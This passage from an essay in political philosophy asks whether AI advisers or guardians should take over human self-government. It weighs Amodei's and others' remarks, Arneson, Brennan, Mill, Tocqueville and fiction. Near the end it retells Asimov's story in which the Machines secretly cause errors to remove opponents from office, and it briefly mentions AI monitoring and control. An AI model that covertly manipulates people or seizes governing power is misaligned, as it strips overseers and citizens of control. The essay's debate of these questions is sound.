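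In November Amodei distinguished governing from completing tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but took a "mixed" view of letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He accepted that some of this automation might need limits, for example if AI builds the next AI too autonomously. Castro adds that Amodei linked his defence of self-determination to old arguments about autocracy, which can also promise faster decisions.

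Amodei would turn some decisions over to AI for the sake of safety but refuses to trade self-determination for security. These positions are compatible if a legitimate government decides what to turn over and can take it back. A harder problem is that some tasks are acts of government. The adviser could write a housing code from start to finish, just as it could write software, but if the housing code took effect without a vote, the adviser would be governing. Amodei's distinction therefore depends on what happens to the draft after the AI finishes it.

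The heads of rival companies have been briefer. Castro reports that in November OpenAI's Sam Altman also called gradually handing society's future to AI a "terrible idea". In September he had warned the United Nations Security Council about systems that "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote his post against a "handover" after an Anthropic breakthrough on a famous mathematics problem. In these remarks, neither man specified which decisions people would keep, or how they would keep them.

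Amodei complained that some rivals repeat phrases like "human control and agency" without changing what they build. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about most of the industry, writing that "The Plan is No Plan". He thinks most AI leaders have no better solution than a handover, which they know people don't want, so they talk about doing something democratic and hope that humans and wiser AIs will work out the rest. He praises a post by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, who would use monitoring and well-aligned AIs to control dangerous ones. But that approach needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz points out that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

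The journalist Garrison Lovely objects that the public never got to decide whether to build AI at all. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) argues that a democratic process for so powerful a technology would begin with that decision. When Anthropic and a nonprofit asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude, the company remained free to ignore their answers. Lovely is confident that no public would vote to build machines that replace its own labour, but that is a guess, and the objection doesn't depend on it. People who can adjust an AI system but can't refuse it don't control the agenda. In the city, choosing aims would have to include choosing whether to have an adviser.

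The charge that there is no plan fits Altman's and Wang's remarks well. It is a little unfair to Ball, who himself says that the industry lacks a positive vision for its institutions and that his team has more questions than answers.

### Conditions for following an AI's proposal

Heidari and Mohseni come closer to a plan, though they wrote it for science. They welcome AI's help in generating hypotheses, suggesting research agendas and checking results. They ask people to set the standards for judging proposals, to have reasons they can state for endorsing what they adopt, to keep real authority to reject proposals, and, when they override the AI, to do so openly so that others can contest the override. They don't ask people to disregard a better proposal.

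The city could apply these conditions to its housing code. Before the adviser drafted anything, the council would publish what a good code had to achieve. A councillor who voted for the draft would have to give reasons beyond the adviser's recommendation. The council would also need a workable code to fall back on, since it has no real authority to reject a draft if rejecting it would halt every building permit in the city.

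The requirement of openness burdens the people rather than the AI. If the council rejected a draft that would probably have kept 200 families out of shelters, it would have to publish that forecast with its reasons. Residents could then see what harm their self-government was doing and who was suffering it. Councillors might also become too frightened to overrule the adviser, since one bad result was enough to end human policymaking in Slater's story of Landru.

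Heidari and Mohseni recognise that an observer can't tell whether a researcher chose a hypothesis or just accepted the one the AI ranked first. They would therefore have a named person answer for each choice, and would test that person's understanding where science already does so, in examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers. A public hearing could test councillors in the same way. It would expose one who hadn't read the draft, but not one who had memorised the adviser's reasons and would have defended the opposite draft just as fluently.

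These conditions take time, and in medicine delay can lead to deaths. Heidari and Mohseni answer that doctors can use an AI's treatment once trials show that it works, and researchers can find out why later, as happened with general anaesthesia. In an emergency, they would even let the research itself skip the work of understanding, if the stakes were exceptional and a democratic process approved it. They concede that some loss remains. The same approach would suit a new rent subsidy, which the city could try for a year while people studied it, but not a demolition.

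### When the means decide who moves out

Christiano's division assumes that people can choose the aims and leave the means to someone else. But the choice of means often settles questions that matter to people as much as the aim does. Suppose the adviser finds three ways to build the 5,000 homes.

| Plan | Households forced to move | Cost to the city | Who else loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace old rental blocks with towers | 1,200 | $100 million | Shops that served the old blocks |
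| Build on the playing fields | 0 | $160 million | Children on the east side, who have no other park |
| Add storeys across the suburbs | 50 | $400 million | Homeowners who wanted light and quiet |

All three invented plans meet the target. If the council had asked for the homes at the lowest cost, the adviser would have chosen the towers, and 1,200 households would have had to leave. Building on the playing fields costs $60 million more, or $50,000 for each household that could stay. Leaving the park aside, anyone who chooses the towers is judging that forcing a household to move is less bad than spending $50,000. Nobody in the city voted on that judgment, and the tenants in the old blocks would probably have wanted a say in it.

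A defender of the division can answer that avoiding forced moves was an aim all along, and that the council should have said so. The council could now limit forced moves to 100 households and ask the adviser again. This works well for aims people can state in advance, but people often discover what they care about only when they see what a plan would destroy. Perhaps nobody thought to mention the playing fields until the adviser proposed building on them.

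So the council would do better to choose after seeing the plans, and to revise its aims as it went. Heidari and Mohseni reach a similar view of science. They think the people affected should control the goals of research and researchers should control its methods, but that both groups must sometimes decide together because goals and methods overlap. Humans would keep control of both, so this division leaves them more than Christiano's would if AI replaced the legislators.

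The adviser would still have picked these three plans out of thousands, which gives it some of the power that Schattschneider saw in defining the alternatives. The council could reduce that power by asking for the plan best for tenants, the one best for homeowners and the cheapest one, and by letting residents' groups submit their own plans. But the council couldn't look at every trade-off, because a housing code contains thousands of them, down to the width of stairwells. For most of these, the adviser would have to estimate what the residents would have wanted.

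### When the AI already knows what people want

If the adviser can estimate what residents think about stairwells, it might one day do the same for forced moves and playing fields. People would then not need to choose aims, because the AI would already know them.

The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed a system of this kind. Every citizen would have a personal bot, trained on their survey answers and other data they chose to share. The bots would negotiate with one another to write and approve laws, and could reduce the role of politicians or replace them. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, sees the appeal of laws that would draw on everyone's views, not just those of the majority that elected the government, and on far more information than a vote for a candidate contains.

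Lechterman also argues that politicians do more than process preferences, since they know how to negotiate and where to find expertise, and that bots that merely stood in for ordinary citizens might write worse laws. This objection was stronger when chatbots were weak, and has little force against bots that can negotiate and reason better than any politician. He also worries that the system would favour people with more education and free time. A retired lawyer might spend hours correcting her bot while a night-shift cleaner never looked at his. Good bots might need less correction, but that would help the cleaner only if they guessed his views as accurately as the lawyer's.

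Lechterman's more basic criticism is that the proposal leaves out deliberation. Many theorists of democracy think that people fully develop their preferences only by exchanging reasons in public, and that this exchange helps them distinguish their values from impulse and prejudice. For example, a bot that had learned from a tenant's years of complaints about building noise would vote against the towers, even though she might support them after hearing from a family in a shelter.

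A perfect predictor could get around this problem by forecasting the debate too, including the tenant's change of mind. Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise" (1955) comes close to this case. A computer called Multivac settles American elections by questioning a single citizen, this time Norman Muller, a shop clerk from Indiana. It measures his reactions to questions about things like the price of eggs, combines them with its other data about the country, and works out who has won. Muller never names a candidate, but he ends the day proud that the nation has exercised its right to vote through him.

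Heidari and Mohseni reply with their point about elections, that even a certain forecast can't give the winner the authority that comes from citizens deliberating and voting. Other acts work the same way. A friend may be certain that a woman will accept a marriage proposal, but can't make her engaged by announcing it. Likewise, a correct forecast that residents would vote for the towers doesn't give anyone permission to clear the old blocks.

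An instrumentalist won't find this persuasive. Marriage needs consent because the couple's own lives are at stake, but a vote on the towers mainly decides what happens to other people. If the forecast is certain, holding the vote also costs money and keeps families waiting for homes. The election analogy therefore works best for someone who already thinks authority depends on how people reached a decision. Lovett and Zuehl give a reason to think so. On their account, people author only what their actual intentions bring about.

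There are also practical reasons to hold the vote that an instrumentalist can accept. Without a vote, nobody could check Multivac's answer for mistakes by comparing it with a ballot count. Heidari and Mohseni make the related claim that human direction provides a check independent of the AI.

Publishing the forecast before a vote would allow such a comparison, but some residents might change their votes when they heard it. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a published forecast can still be accurate. If support for a plan varies smoothly with the published figure, at least one figure will come true after people have heard it, but there may be more than one. Suppose many residents like to be on the winning side, so that a forecast of 45% support produces 45% and a forecast of 55% produces 55%. Either forecast would be accurate, so the adviser would decide whether the city built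 the towers by choosing which one to publish.

Residents can't debate every stairwell. Communities already reserve full deliberation for important decisions, and Heidari and Mohseni would let people delegate many routine ones while keeping control of the standards. The adviser could then keep estimating what residents want from stairwells, while the residents would vote on the playing fields. Someone would still have to decide which questions are important, and if the adviser did, it might class 1,200 forced moves as a construction detail. The city could guard against that by letting any few hundred residents demand a vote on any clause.

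## Whether valuing self-government over results is procedure fetishism

Critics call it fetishism to insist on a vote when another way of deciding would give better results. They see a vote as a tool for getting good laws. Someone who prefers a worse law because citizens voted for it is, in their view, treating the tool as an end, even though the people who live under that law are worse off.

The charge of procedure fetishism combines two complaints: that people who put self-government ahead of results value the wrong thing, and that they make others worse off by doing so. Either can be true without the other. A carpenter who spends her savings on polishing a hammer has odd priorities but wrongs nobody. A surgeon who insists on operating when a better surgeon is free wrongs the patient, even though wanting to do one's own work is not odd.

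### Two arguments that democracy is a tool

In *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, the philosopher Richard Arneson (2004) borrows the principle that "things belong to people who are good for them" from Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*. Brecht applies it to land and then to political power. Arneson, who calls himself a liberal and a democrat, accepts it for power, and holds that people have a right to a share of power only insofar as their having it leads to the best consequences overall. He thinks it is wrong to give nobles power because of their birth, and just as wrong to suppose that everyone in a modern society is born with a right to an equal say.

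The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Arneson's argument for this view. Political power is power over other people. A tenant who votes on the housing code, for example, is helping to decide whether a stranger gets a flat, not just how she lives herself. Only the protection of other people's rights or interests can justify that power, so only good results can justify a way of sharing it out.

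Kolodny could reply that people also have an interest in not being anyone's inferior, which equal votes protect. In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019), Arneson argues that equal votes may not protect even this interest. He imagines a mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland where every Catholic can vote, but a permanent Protestant majority passes laws that subordinate Catholics. A less democratic government might make Catholics and Protestants there more equal.

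Arneson also imagines five strangers stranded on a mountain and roped together. Three are experienced climbers, and two are novices who demand an equal vote on the route. The experienced climbers are stronger and force the novices to follow them. Arneson sides with the experienced climbers, even if a wrong turn would mean only broken bones or a night in the cold, and even if the descent lasts a lifetime. They would let anyone unclip and go down alone, so they are using force to protect the other people on the rope, not to keep the novices safe for their own good.

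The example is persuasive partly because all five want to get down alive and the climbers' records show who can manage it. In the lifelong version, they would also have to decide how to share the food and when to rest, and knowing the mountain doesn't make anyone a better judge of fair shares.

In *What Is Democracy Worth?* (2016), an essay republished by the free-market think tank FEE, Jason Brennan argues that democracy is valuable only as a tool, like a hammer, and that if we find a better one we are obliged to use it. He contrasts hammers with paintings and persons. People value some paintings for who made them, so an ugly scribble by Picasso on a napkin might sell for a fortune, and persons matter as ends in themselves. He also compares voters to a jury, whose job is to discover whether the defendant is guilty. Supporters of juries would give them up, he says, if they learned that some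 other method was more accurate. The publisher's description of Brennan's *Against Democracy* adds that citizens have a right to competent government, much as defendants have a right to a fair trial.

Brennan argues that some laws, such as one permitting child abuse, would be monstrous however many people voted for them. This refutes the view that a majority's approval makes a law just. But it doesn't show that democracy is valuable only for its results, because someone can believe both that such a law would be monstrous and that it matters who makes the laws.

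Neither argument by itself favours an AI ruler. Arneson supports democracy for its results, including its possible effects on citizens' public spirit and willingness to cooperate. He also denies that competent people have a right to rule. On his view, the AI adviser has no more claim to power than the council, and power should go wherever it does the most good.

### The lawyers' complaint about procedure

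American lawyers use the same phrase for a different problem. Nicholas Bagley (2019), in *The Procedure Fetish*, criticises the legal steps that a government agency must complete before it can act, such as conducting studies, consulting the public and defending its rule in court. He thinks these steps often fail to make agencies legitimate or to stop industries from capturing them, although lawyers defend them on both grounds. He counted 106 reported challenges to agency rules in the federal courts in Washington, D.C., from 2015 and 2016. Regulated businesses or their trade associations brought 66 of them, and public interest groups brought 30.

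Liberals who want government to build more, including the journalist Ezra Klein, have since taken up Bagley's argument, according to an essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Bagley stresses that Congress and the president could still restrain an agency that had fewer procedures to follow, so his argument is not against elections. In the city, someone who agreed with him might abolish the fourth environmental study of a block of flats and leave the final vote with the council. But his complaint does apply to some ways of protecting human decisions from AI. If councillors had to hold a hearing and publish reasons for every clause the adviser drafted, the city might get fewer homes without giving residents any more influence over them.

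### What authorship costs when people can take advice

The cost of self-government depends on what people do with the AI's advice. Suppose an AI sends a national legislature 100 good proposals a year on matters like hospitals, roads and clean air. The legislature rejects five, and each rejection costs 40 lives. The cost is

5 rejections × 40 lives = 200 lives a year.

These figures are only illustrative. If the accepted proposals also save 40 lives each, a legislature without an adviser would fail to save 4,000 lives a year. A legislature that usually accepts its adviser's proposals gets 95% of the benefit and keeps its power to refuse. Critics who compare rule by AI with unaided human rule would therefore, in this case, overstate the number of lives lost to self-government by a factor of twenty.

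The average could also be misleading in the other direction, because people don't reject advice at random. They may resist the proposals that are least familiar or require the most of them, and Bentham's Bulldog expects those to be the most important ones. If one of the five rejected proposals would have saved 10,000 lives and the other four 40 each, rejecting all five would mean 10,160 lives not saved. A legislature could avoid any such loss by accepting every proposal, but it's doubtful that it would then be deciding at all.

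### How much cost is acceptable

Arneson and Brennan would not accept worse results for the sake of self-government. On their view, the AI should take over these decisions from the legislature if that would save the 200 people, or even one person, and do no greater harm elsewhere.

Others would weigh the lives against the value of self-government. Kapelner, in a thesis defending democracy, argues that democracy's non-instrumental value gives strong reasons to uphold it, but that emergencies and other circumstances can outweigh them. If the country has 50 million people and its government will spend up to $10 million to save a life, the 200 lives are worth $2 billion by that standard, or $40 a year for each inhabitant. Many people would pay that much for a part in making their laws. But the loss might not be shared evenly. If all five rejected proposals concerned one rare disease, the deaths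 would all be among its few patients, and nearly everyone else would enjoy self-government at no risk.

A third answer is that people may accept worse results for the sake of governing themselves, but only until the results become gravely unjust. Halstead (2016), in *High Stakes Instrumentalism*, finds that many leading democratic theorists hold some version of this view. Christiano sets the limits at democratic rights, liberal rights and an economic minimum for everyone. Rawls would let a majority do less for the poor than justice requires, but not deny them what they need to live.

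| Acceptable cost | What happens to the five decisions | How victims without a vote count |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AI makes them if that saves lives overall | Exactly as much as voters |
| A weighed amount | The legislature keeps them if self-government is worth more than 200 lives | As a cost, though they get no share in authorship |
| Any amount short of grave injustice | The legislature keeps them unless a rejection is gravely unjust | They have protection only from grave wrongs |

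The threshold in the last row depends on the kind of harm as well as its size. Forty deaths because the legislature refused treatment to an unpopular minority would plainly be an injustice, but forty extra road deaths under a speed limit that applies to everyone may not be. Halstead applies the test to each decision separately, so a legislature that failed it once would lose control of that decision and keep the others. Many small harms could therefore pass the test individually but add up to an intolerable one.

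Halstead argues that democracies routinely cross such limits in most areas of policy, though theorists usually treat these cases as rare exceptions. His examples include the invasion of Iraq, factory farming, weak climate policy, and American drug laws, under which about 560,000 people were in jail or prison for non-violent offences in 2010. His argument also needs the premise that some undemocratic way of deciding would avoid these wrongs, and he says he is unsure whether one exists. An AI that decided better would make that premise true. People who accept the threshold would then have to give up much more than they probably expect, unless they dispute Halstead's examples. Immigration controls are one of the easier examples to dispute, since he himself says that most reasonable moral theories, not all of them, condemn today's controls as severely unjust.

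### Victims who have no vote

Children bear the results of laws they had no part in making. Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025), in *Give Parents the Vote*, blame children's weak political power for schools staying closed when bars and restaurants reopened during the Covid pandemic. They would let parents vote on their children's behalf. Fishkin (2025) rejects the proposal and notes that the system already represents children, like other non-voters, through the choices of voters in their community. This gives children some protection, because many voters have children and all were once children.

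Foreigners and future people can't rely on a country's self-government to protect them. Halstead blames drug prohibition for huge violence in the countries that produce drugs, and cites about 30,000 deaths in Mexico's drug war. He also cites a chance of more than 1% that greenhouse gases will warm the planet by over 6°C, which could be catastrophic for people not yet born. He adds that even strongly nationalist theories don't give a country the right to impose massive harm on outsiders or later generations.

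The weighing rule is hardest to justify to victims who had no share in self-government. A voter who suffers from a bad law at least had a share in the good that supposedly made up for it. If the 200 people who die are foreigners downwind of a power station, they had no such share, and the fact that the decision expressed other people's shared intentions gives them no reason to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point about war. Citizens may owe it to one another to respect a vote, but if the vote is for an unjust attack on another country, the wrong to its people can outweigh that duty.

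Handing decisions to an AI would help outsiders only if the AI took their interests into account. A country could just as easily install an AI adviser that served only the country's own citizens, and it might exploit foreigners more skilfully than any parliament. Arneson's standard is impartial, so he would have to reject such an adviser. But voters who ignore foreigners now may never agree to install an impartial one.

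### Goods that depend on how they come about

Defenders of self-government can answer the charge of fetishism by pointing to other things whose value depends on how they came about. A lonely man could hire someone to spend evenings with him and remember his birthday, and he might enjoy those evenings more than evenings with a friend, but he wouldn't have a friend. A woman who has trained for a marathon would defeat her purpose by taking a taxi to the finish, even though she would arrive sooner. We don't normally accuse people who want a real friend, or who want to run the race themselves, of mistaking a means for an end.

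Destri (2020), in *Extrinsic Democratic Proceduralism*, discusses the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. People value the pen for its own sake, rather than for how well it writes, because of its part in ending slavery. Destri argues that people can likewise value democracy for its own sake because of something else, such as its treating citizens as free and equal. A defender of democracy therefore doesn't have to say that voting is good just because it is voting. Brennan concedes, in his remarks about the napkin, that people value some things for who made them. He denies that laws are among those things, but the comparison with a hammer doesn't prove it.

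This is a good answer to the complaint that people who care about authorship value the wrong thing, but a poor one to the people harmed by worse decisions. The marathon runner who refuses a taxi loses only her own time, but if she were carrying medicine to a patient, she ought to take the taxi. Nobody should let a museum guard die in a fire to save Lincoln's pen. A housing code is like a friendship in some ways, but it is also like the medicine because other people need it to work.

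### Running one's own life badly

People are also free to run their own lives badly. A man may turn down a well-paid job that would have suited him, or marry someone his friends can see is wrong for him, and an adviser who knew better would have no right to overrule him. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an argument that if individuals may make some bad decisions for themselves, then a group may make bad or even unjust decisions about the activities its members share.

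The comparison works well for a choir that votes to sing too difficult a piece, but less well for a country, as one can see by asking who the 200 victims are. Suppose citizens rejected the five proposals in a referendum in which 60% of adults voted and 55% of voters chose to reject. Suppose also that a fifth of the population are children and that the deaths fell evenly across the population.

| Who died | Number |
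|---|---|
| Adults who voted to reject the proposals | 53 |
| Adults who voted to accept them | 43 |
| Adults who didn't vote | 64 |
| Children | 40 |

Only about a quarter of the dead made the mistake that killed them, by voting against the proposals. Only they resemble the man who married badly, and not by much, because none of them could have changed the result alone. The adults who voted for the proposals had tried to prevent the deaths. They might still regard the referendum as a fair way to settle the matter, as Stilz regarded the election Kerry lost, but accepting a fair defeat is different from choosing a risk for oneself. As with Arneson's climbers, a person who overrules a bad collective decision is protecting others, so a right to harm oneself doesn't justify letting the decision stand.

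Parenthood is a better comparison for defenders of self-government. Parents make decisions every day that affect their children, and many decide worse than a trained expert would. A couple may choose a mediocre school or serve poor food, but the state leaves the child with them unless they neglect or abuse it. This looks like the threshold rule, applied to decisions that can harm people who have no say in them.

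An instrumentalist can explain the rule by its results, since officials make mistakes and taking children from home hurts them. But if an agency could move every child to slightly better parents without causing any distress, most people would probably still object, which suggests that results aren't the whole explanation. However, much of what justifies parents' authority may be that they love their children and share a life with them. A majority has no such bond with strangers across town, let alone abroad.

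Whether people ought to do something is a different question from who should have the power to make them do it. Arneson imagines refugees drowning off a beach where a few sunbathers have lifeguard training and can save everyone if the rest follow orders. He concludes that the rest have a duty to obey. Most people would agree, and would also say that the legislature ought to have accepted the five proposals. Showing that someone may remove its power to refuse requires a further argument. Instrumentalists argue that the predictable deaths justify removing it, while someone who accepts a threshold would agree only if the refusals were gravely unjust as well as wrong.

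### Who judges the results

Anyone who wants to give power to whoever gets the best results must say who decides which results are best. Arneson admits this difficulty when he discusses epistocracy. Examiners can test whether people know the facts and reason well about means, but a clever person can use both skills for bad ends. The ability to recognise justice matters most, and he says nobody has any idea how to build a neutral test for it. He also considers giving power to a party committed to one theory of justice, which he calls the Bolshevik strategy, and grants that its record is horrible. Developers who trained an AI ruler on a single moral theory would be following the same strategy.

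Brennan's comparison with a jury fails here. DNA evidence has shown that some convicted people were innocent, but nothing comparable can check a judgment about justice.

Even a count of lives doesn't always settle which result is better. Suppose one of the rejected proposals was a lower speed limit that each year would have saved 40 lives and added ten hours of driving for each of 10 million drivers. That is 100 million extra hours, or about 285 years of driving for each life saved. A legislature could reasonably decide that this was too much, in which case it is unclear whether the rejection was a mistake. An instrumentalist can reply that the question has a right answer and that the AI may know it, but citizens would have to take the AI's word on a matter they disagree about.

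The reply from disagreement doesn't work for every rejection of an AI's proposal, though. If the AI proposed moving an ambulance station to a site where it would save 40 more patients a year, without making anyone else wait longer or pay more, citizens of almost any outlook would agree that the new site was better. If a legislature kept the old site, its only reason for accepting those deaths would be the value of having made the decision itself.

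## Whether humans under a benevolent AI guardian would lose anything

Suppose the adviser moved the ambulance station, then took over the schools and the housing code, and ran everything so well that the residents lived longer, easier lives. They would be under guardianship, which is rule over people for their own good by someone they don't control. A resident who objected could no longer point to patients who died waiting or to families in shelters. The question of whether she would still have a complaint is much older than AI, since it also arises under a kind and clever king.

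In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill attacked the common saying that despotism would be the best government if one could be sure of a good despot. He grants the despot good laws, fair courts and light taxes. He notes that this is a large concession, because such a ruler would have to watch over every district with only twenty-four hours in the day, though an AI might manage it. Mill objects to what would happen to everyone else. He thinks few people think hard about something unless their conclusions might have some practical effect, so he expects people with no influence over public affairs to stop learning about them, stop caring, and put their energy into comfort and amusement.

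Mill even thought that in an advanced country a good despot does more harm than a bad one, because mild rule saps people's energy. He argued that nearly two generations of mild rule under Augustus left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius. This warning is weaker for an AI guardian, which needn't grow old and leave its power to someone worse. But it still applies if the guardian breaks down or someone changes its goals, and the people who have to take over have no experience of governing.

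Alexis de Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America*, feared something similar about twenty years earlier. He expected democratic nations to get guardians rather than tyrants, under a power that was "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would rarely force anyone to act, but it would surround people with small rules until they gave up using their own will. They might not mind, because they would have elected their guardians. Tocqueville was inclined to think freedom more necessary in small matters than in great ones, because people deal with small matters every day, and those who lose the habit of managing them will also choose their rulers badly. If he was right, residents who vote on the playing fields but leave the stairwells to the adviser are giving up the decisions they most need to make themselves.

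Immanuel Kant, in *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), put more of the blame on the people under guardianship. He defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance, and thought most adults remained immature out of laziness and fear. They find it convenient, he wrote, to have a book that understands for them, a pastor who has a conscience for them and a doctor who chooses their diet. In a 1793 essay he made a different complaint, which doesn't depend on whether the subjects become lazy. He called paternal government, which treats its subjects as children who can't tell what is good for them, the greatest despotism imaginable.

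### A prediction and a complaint

Mill objects to guardianship on two grounds. He predicts that it would make people passive, which could turn out to be false, and he argues that it would wrong them even if they flourished, a moral complaint that their flourishing could not refute. He imagines a despot who allows a free press and elected councils, and says that the citizens would still be "legally slaves" because the despot could take it all back. Pettit makes the same point with his example of a kindly master. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2024), in *Why We Shouldn’t Want to Be the Pets of Super-intelligent Machines*, draws on Pettit to argue that superintelligent AI would be disastrous even if it were friendly.

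A little evidence supports the prediction. In 1976 the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin studied two floors of a nursing home in Connecticut. The administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for their own days, and each could choose a plant to look after. On the other floor he stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents, and the nurses watered the plants. Residents on the first floor became happier and more active. The study was small, and caring for a plant isn't governing, but the result fits Tocqueville's remark about small matters.

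An AI guardian could apply this research by giving everyone a plant to look after, running debating clubs, teaching history well and leaving people plenty to organise for themselves. Mill didn't think a despot could do this for long. If people are educated to be more than machines, he argued, they will sooner or later demand control of their own affairs. The despot must then obey public opinion and so stop being a despot, suppress it, or live in constant conflict that he will eventually lose. So Mill would expect people who stayed active and educated under an AI guardian to end up governing themselves.

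His argument assumes that the ruler is weaker than a united people, which may not be true of a superintelligence. He also didn't consider that the ruler might win every argument. A guardian that could persuade anyone would never need to suppress public opinion or give in to it.

### What people would still decide

Proposals and stories about AI guardians differ greatly in what they leave to people. Parekh lists the five forms of AI rule in Scott Alexander's essay as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Most of the names recall human models. Kemal Atatürk remade Turkey's institutions from above. A ruler like him decides which institutions people will have but may let them run those institutions afterwards. If voters could dismiss an AI president or parliament, they would keep the power they have to remove a city council. In political philosophy, a night-watchman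 state only protects people from force, theft and fraud, so an AI limited to that job would leave nearly everything else to them.

In the fifth form, people would make one very large decision, which is to ask a godlike AI to arrange the world. After that, they would make only the decisions the AI chose to leave them.

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a dozen possible outcomes of advanced AI, several of which involve a guardian. Guardians also appear in fiction. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers called the Machines coordinate the world economy. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is about humanoids, robots built to serve people and guard them from harm. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels (from 1987) portray a rich and tolerant civilisation run by vast AIs called Minds.

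| Guardian | What people still decide | What they can't decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's gatekeeper | Almost everything | Whether to build another superintelligence |
| Tegmark's benevolent dictator | Which of many kinds of community to live in | The rules that apply in all of them |
| Tegmark's protector god | Everything, as far as they can tell | Whatever the AI secretly arranges |
| Banks's Minds | Their private lives and, by vote, a few great questions such as war | How their world runs from day to day |
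| Asimov's Machines | Laws and offices, on paper | Where the economy is going |
| Williamson's humanoids | Almost nothing | Whether to drive, handle a sharp tool or be unhappy |

The middle rows are the hardest to judge. In Asimov's story, the head of the world government notices small errors in the economy, such as a canal that is behind schedule. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, works out that the Machines are causing them on purpose to quietly move members of an anti-Machine society out of important jobs, because harm to the Machines would harm humanity. Elections and offices still exist, but nobody can use them to change course.

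Several people who build AI admire the Culture. Parekh reports that Elon Musk calls Banks's novels the best picture of an AI future, and that Dario Amodei once named the Culture as the closest picture of a good one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, objected in his essay "Amputation of Destiny" (2008) that the humans in the Culture are no longer the main characters of their own story, because they live alongside beings who surpass them in every way and do everything that matters. He would prefer that the first superintelligence not be a person, so that humans have room to grow into larger roles.

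Yudkowsky's criticism is only partly about government. The humans in the Culture could vote every week and still be minor characters, and a cleverer neighbour with no power over them could make them feel just as small. His remedy, an AI that isn't a person, might leave people with nobody to envy, but it wouldn't give them a vote, and the AI could still make all their laws.

### The case that something is lost

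Teslo argues that even the hopeful pictures of life with superintelligence leave out much of what people value about being human. Most assume that AI will replace human work, and she finds almost no good answers to how people would remain useful to one another. A nurse under the adviser's rule might have a comfortable income but no patients to care for. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, she adds that Silicon Valley has reversed its founding myth, because technologists now openly aim to reduce human agency for the first time.

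People could lose their usefulness without losing self-government, or the reverse. A city could automate every job and keep its council, or let the AI adviser make its laws while nurses went on working. But Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, thinks, like Ball, that people get their bargaining power from being needed, so the two losses may happen together. Millions of Americans run the banks, sit on juries and keep the water clean, and nobody can ignore all of them for long.

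In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), the essayist Jack Despain Zhou denies that a guardian could act for humanity at all. He sees every person, group and AI as a coalition of wills struggling for control. No arrangement lets all of them win, he argues, so a permanent peace creates permanent losers, who are right to reject it. He also thinks people are right to put humans first, as parents are right to put their children first. He wants it on record that he does not consent to any handover.

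Elections also create losers, but a homeowner who loses the vote on the towers can campaign again in four years, and the winners know it. Under a godlike AI that had arranged the world as it saw fit, she might never get another chance. Zhou's argument is therefore strongest against arrangements that nobody can reopen. A guardian could reply that it would let people reopen most disputes, or let each district settle them differently, as Tegmark's benevolent dictator does, but the guardian would still choose which disputes those were.

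Zhou also offers evidence from the present. A friend of his asked Claude to improve the computer-assisted speed record for a Pokémon game that the friend had never raced, and had the world record a couple of days later. The emails and presentations Zhou receives all seem to be in Claude's voice, but Anthropic's Fable 5.2 can often identify him as the author from as few as ten or twelve of his own messages, and he is proud of having developed his own style over years of work. The people whose slides sound alike gave up their own styles without being forced to, which is the mildness Tocqueville described. Still, one writer's experience is weak evidence about a whole society, and Zhou knows of artists who have made strange and original work with these models.

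### The case that little is lost

In Asimov's story, the head of the world government is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its future. Calvin answers that it never really had one, since people were always at the mercy of wars, weather and economic forces they didn't understand. Most of the city's residents could similarly claim that they never really had a say in what the council does. Suppose a resident spends three hours a year, about one waking hour in two thousand, reading about candidates and voting. If the adviser took over, she would get those hours back. Her life would otherwise stay the same, including her friends, children and choir, though her rent might be lower.

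Time is a poor measure of what matters to someone, who may spend only three hours at her own wedding. Many people also take part in governing something, even if they may have no influence on national law. They sit on school boards, run tenants' associations and argue about the choir's budget. How much they would lose under a guardian depends on whether it took over those activities too. A guardian that acted only as a night watchman would leave them alone, whereas Williamson's humanoids would forbid anything they considered too dangerous, including a choir trip.

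In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines what people would do if machines could do everything better. He distinguishes a world in which nobody needs to work from one in which even shopping, exercise and raising children no longer need human effort. Much would remain even in the second world, including pleasure, rich experience and activities done for their own sake. People could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole without carrying it there. Other purposes would depend on what people mean to one another. For example, a grandmother may want her grandson to cook her birthday dinner even if a robot could cook a better one.

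This is a convincing reply to the fear that life would be empty, and it largely answers Teslo's worry about usefulness, because the grandson is still useful to his grandmother. It answers the worry about self-government less well. Golfers choose an obstacle and still get the ball into the hole, but residents who held a model parliament for fun would know that its votes passed no laws.

People could want laws from one another in the way they want dinner from their grandmother, which may give a guardian that cared about their wishes a reason to leave them some lawmaking. But this comparison, like the one with friendship, is little comfort to anyone harmed by worse laws.

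### Children, pets and retired people

Parents are supposed to make themselves unnecessary, which limits the comparison supporters of guardianship can draw with children who live happily under rulers they didn't choose. Tocqueville says the mild power he feared would resemble a parent's only if it prepared people for adulthood, and that it tries to keep them in childhood instead. Mill accepted some undemocratic rule on the same condition. Chiu and Taylor, in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot*, explain that he wanted an enlightened despot to cultivate the virtues democracy needs, such as industriousness, and so prepare for the end of despotic rule.

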